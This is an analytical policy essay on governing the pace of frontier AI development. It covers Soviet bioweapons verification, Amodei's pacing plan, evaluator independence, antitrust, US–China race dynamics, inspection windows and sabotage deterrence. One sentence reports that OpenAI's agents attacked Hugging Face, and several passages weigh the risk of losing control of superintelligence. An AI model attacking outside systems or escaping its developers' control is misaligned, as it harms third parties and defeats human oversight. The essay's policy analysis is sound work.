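The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile such weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical research but secretly worked on weapons. At its height, the whole biological weapons programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites.

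In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the West within months, and American officials suspected a weapons accident. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Satellites could photograph the laboratories, but a building for making vaccines looks much like one for making biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody a right to inspect the site.

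Western governments learned the true scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

The Soviet case is the closer match for AI, because a secret AI data centre could also pass for a civilian one. But biological laboratories need little electricity, while a cluster of 500,000 H100s would need about a gigawatt. Commercial satellites now let private analysts look at sites that only a few governments could photograph in the 1970s. However, power use and satellite images mostly help with finding the building. An insider took about 15 years to reveal what Biopreparat was doing, and an AI project might need only a few months once its chips were running.

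## Proposals to make development visible or slower

Outsiders can find most large data centres, but they usually have no right to know what AI systems companies are training in them. Several proposals would give governments or independent evaluators that right, and some would also limit how fast companies could develop AI. The head of one of these companies has proposed the most detailed plan for American law.

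### Amodei's plan for frontier companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a federal law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists what they would require:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
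- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in large banks.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
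- An agency would set safety and security requirements for models above certain levels of capability, and block any that failed to meet them.

The plan's main strength is that it covers models before release, including those a company never intends to sell. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it also wouldn't require the government to show that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on compute, which would become less effective as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less.

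The waiting period would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It has also delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, until January, to improve security.

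The length of the wait limits how many times a year a new model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. At that pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days would often prevent a model from helping to build its immediate successor.

But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. A company might also avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one they cleared.

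The plan also depends on inspectors who are willing and able to find problems. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports outside audits but doubts they will be effective. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi thinks neither has fully kept the promise, because both have trade secrets to protect.

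The evaluators' independence is also in question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, which has had six researchers inside Anthropic since October, is partly funded by a foundation whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is some evidence of its independence. The article also reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns that much from a client has a strong reason to keep the client happy. Evaluators chosen and paid by the government would be more credible.

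### The employees' letter and a ban on superintelligence

In July, employees of the leading companies had asked for a more modest measure in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

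The employees' statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its training for a time because of the attack, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). OpenAI endorsed the statement.

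The best argument for the letter is that the tools will take time to build. Inspectors, for example, don't yet have reliable devices for checking what chips are doing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi warns that if governments and companies wait until they need to slow down, they may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods. But the letter doesn't say when anyone should use the tools, so a company could support it without slowing development.

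Some members of Congress think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute had called for a ban that would last until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so.

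A ban would spare officials from having to trust a company's safety case or weigh a small chance of disaster against large profits. But nobody can test whether a model is superintelligent before training it, so a workable ban would have to stop development at some earlier level of capability. It would then resemble Amodei's thresholds, except that no amount of safety evidence would let a company past the last one.

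Amodei rejects both a ban and a pause. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Demis Hassabis had said at Davos in January that he thought he would support one.

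### Regulatory capture and smaller firms

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, or using regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements. Sacks accepts that losing control of superintelligence is a legitimate worry, but thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger well beyond the evidence.

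In August 2026 Sacks attacked a related proposal from Hassabis for a body modelled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry polices brokers under government supervision. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to queue for approval, much as new drugs and aircraft wait years for theirs, while China gets ahead.

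A company can gain from a rule it also has to follow. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains that evaluators are a burden for Anthropic while it alone accepts them, but could become an advantage once the law requires them for its rivals too. If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04% at one earning $50 billion.

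How many smaller firms a law would affect depends on its thresholds. Hot Air carries a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation starts at 10²⁵ operations, although today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the final law keeps both the computing and financial tests, few small companies would have to comply. The spending test would also cover rich start-ups with no revenue, which California's law mostly exempts.

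Amodei's plan contains some things that a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to request. He opposes broad federal preemption of state laws and says that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. The waiting period would burden the leading company most, because it would have to keep the most capable model out of research. Incumbents could still shape the details in their favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself.

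Without a permanent regulator, the government may still intervene, but less predictably. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point to the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. They propose a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and encourage competition. This is a good answer to Sacks if the agency has enough staff and firm deadlines, but without them it could create the queue he fears.

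### Trump's position

Trump rejects the warnings and the proposed slowdown. He has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also says that whoever wins AI wins. At the signing of the September accord, he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*).

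After Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation because they profit from it. Stigler's argument supports Sacks's suspicions. It also weakens Trump's objection by explaining why companies might ask for rules that would not ruin them.

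Because Trump can veto a strict law, narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks both parties might support requiring companies to protect model weights from theft, and possibly whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Wiblin wants stronger regulation, and poll answers often change when people hear about drawbacks, but the result suggests the issue doesn't divide voters along party lines.

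### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Companies could try to slow down together without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

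Within hours, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly supported versions of the proposal. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies reduced the value of their products by agreeing to slow down, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite the employees' July letter, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

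The public evidence of an agreement is weak. Executives can support the same policy without promising each other anything, and the law gives companies broad protection when they ask the government for regulation. The companies also don't seem to have slowed down together. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

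AI companies that privately agreed to limit how fast they develop AI would have difficulty defending the agreement under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is unsafe.

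A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute wouldn't stop customers from suing, so a reliable antitrust waiver would probably need an act of Congress. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and suggests structured safety talks. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate.

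### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

An American law or agreement would leave Chinese developers free to continue. In his November essay, Amodei estimated that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Hot Air reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. That comparison leaves out unreleased American models, but it suggests that a long halt could erase the American lead.

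A halt would use up a lead more slowly than one might expect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, this source of progress shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A 90-day halt would therefore leave the leader ahead, and Amodei's waiting period would not even stop all research. The 81% comes from fitting the model to assumed lags, not from measuring how much China learns from American companies.

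Gan also finds that a delay before the leader uses its newest model for research, much like Amodei's waiting period, lowers the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world if the follower keeps racing. The delay slows the leader most near the end of the race, so the follower can catch up when both have very capable models. In Gan's model, the follower also learns about safety only half as fast.

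Amodei proposes making it harder for China to catch up. He supports three bills on chips and export controls, and wants companies to protect their models better against theft and copying. In Gan's model, this gives the leader more time, because a follower that learns less from the leader takes longer to catch up.

These measures may also make Chinese cooperation less likely. The New Indian Express sees a tension in Amodei's request that the United States both slow down and widen its lead. It describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the trailing country may race because the leader has paused. The trailing country stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and restricting its chips doesn't have the same effect. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". But China's safety framework warns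 that AI is beginning to accelerate its own development, so the Chinese government may share some of his concerns.

### The case for winning first

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives three reasons to reject the argument that the United States should take a large risk to win the race rather than slow down and lose: the United States might lose anyway, the race could start a war, and the winner might lose control of what it had built. The argument assumes that one country's superintelligence could dominate the world.

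A war could start before either country had superintelligence. Each government might fear that the other was about to use AI to find its nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or to build an impenetrable missile defence. That would give it a reason to strike while its own weapons still worked. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome all the possible countermeasures. But even a mistaken fear of losing its nuclear deterrent might lead a government to act too quickly in a crisis.

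The risk of losing control of a superintelligence reduces the value of building it first. Suppose a racing country has an 80% chance of getting there first, and the winner has a 50% chance of controlling what it builds. The country then has a 40% chance of ending up with a superintelligence it controls. If slowing down cut its chance of being first to 60% but raised its chance of control to 80%, the combined chance would rise to 48%. If its chance of control rose only to 60%, the combined chance would fall to 36%, and racing would look better.

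These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree that China is a threat can disagree about racing. Someone who thinks a few extra months would greatly improve safety will want to slow down. Someone who thinks the extra months would achieve little, or that the danger is already small, will care more about being first. The argument for racing is weakest if both countries can slow down, because then neither has to give up its position.

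### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Amodei's September essay proposed several levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between was a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compared to the Cold War treaties limiting missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but The New Indian Express points out that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were harder to detect. An AI agreement would likewise be stronger if it limited things inspectors could check, such as chips and large training runs.

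Countries can keep such an agreement only if each has time to respond when the other cheats. In Gan's main example, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research, with the follower still six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes capability research when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time.

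The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep getting more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research speed doubles every year, because four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore needs less time to catch up. One that starts after two years needs 5.7 months.

Inspectors then have to work faster too. If they made four checks in the first 12-month window, they could do one every three months. To fit four checks into 5.7 months, they would need one about every six weeks. The cost of monitoring rises until it exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, this happens when the window falls below 6.9 months:

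| Conditions | How long the countries can keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They can't keep it even at the start |

The AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 includes a five-year pause, almost twice the longest period in the table. The countries could make their agreement last longer by improving monitoring or responding to cheating faster. They could also limit the number of new chips, since the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing.

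Export controls on chips may make an agreement easier to enforce, even though they make it harder to negotiate. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The exact dates depend on how much Gan assumes each country values an agreement. His monitoring costs also leave out the danger that inspectors will learn military or commercial secrets, which could make a real agreement shorter or impossible. Even when an agreement is possible in the model, both countries may still race if each expects the other to. But the main argument, that a fixed inspection schedule gets weaker every year if compute keeps growing, doesn't depend on the dates. Negotiators should therefore plan for inspections to become more frequent.

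Amodei says that the White House arranged a hotline with China in September for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is building.

### Threatening sabotage

Without an agreement, countries might restrain one another through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain world dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and later attack power stations or bomb data centres. Because each state would expect sabotage, none would try.

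Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is attractive as a deterrent because it needs no treaty or trust. Large data centres are also easy targets, and a state might prefer damaging one to letting a rival become all-powerful. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a state has to judge how close its rival is to success.

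Suppose that p is the probability a state gives to its rival gaining a decisive lead unless it acts now. L is what the state would lose if that happened, and C is the cost of sabotage, including the risk of war. If sabotage is certain to work, it is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose a rival's AI project would do 100 units of harm if it is dangerous, and attacking it would do 20. The state should then attack if the probability that the project is dangerous is above 20%. A state that wrongly estimates the probability at 10% will let a dangerous project finish, and one that wrongly estimates it at 30% may start a war over a data centre that serves ordinary customers. American intelligence also overestimated a threat when it put the number of Soviet missiles too high. AI could be harder to judge than missiles, because a satellite can't show what a model can do.

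The threat of sabotage could also make projects harder to see, because a government that expected an attack would have a reason to hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to agree on which projects are dangerous and to use inspections that protect secrets, so that nobody attacks by mistake. But countries with good enough inspections would already have much of what a verified agreement needs, so sabotage makes more sense as a punishment for breaking an agreement than as a substitute for one.

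The time limit Gan describes also applies here. If a hidden project could catch up in six months, its rivals would have less than six months to find it, decide that it was dangerous and disable it. Once several copies of the finished model existed, destroying the original data centre would no longer eliminate the model.

### Publishing the research

Openness could reduce the reward for racing, as it does in Gan's model of competing companies. If companies released the weights of their AI models, anyone could also study them for hidden dangers. A letter that Willison discusses defends open models as part of a long tradition of building on other people's technology.

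Anthropic did not sign that letter. Amodei replied that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States. He said Anthropic had never advocated banning open models, but he wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

His concern is strongest for the most dangerous models. A company can correct a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and those people can train away the safeguards. A waiting period would also be hard to enforce on people in other countries who had their own copies. In Gan's model, the follower catches up more easily when knowledge spreads faster, so slowing down alone is riskier for the leader.

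Publishing methods is most useful when everyone who can use them has accepted the same limits. Until then, companies could publish dated test scores for all their models, including unreleased ones. Rivals might hurry if the scores were close, but governments would have better evidence to decide when to slow the companies down.
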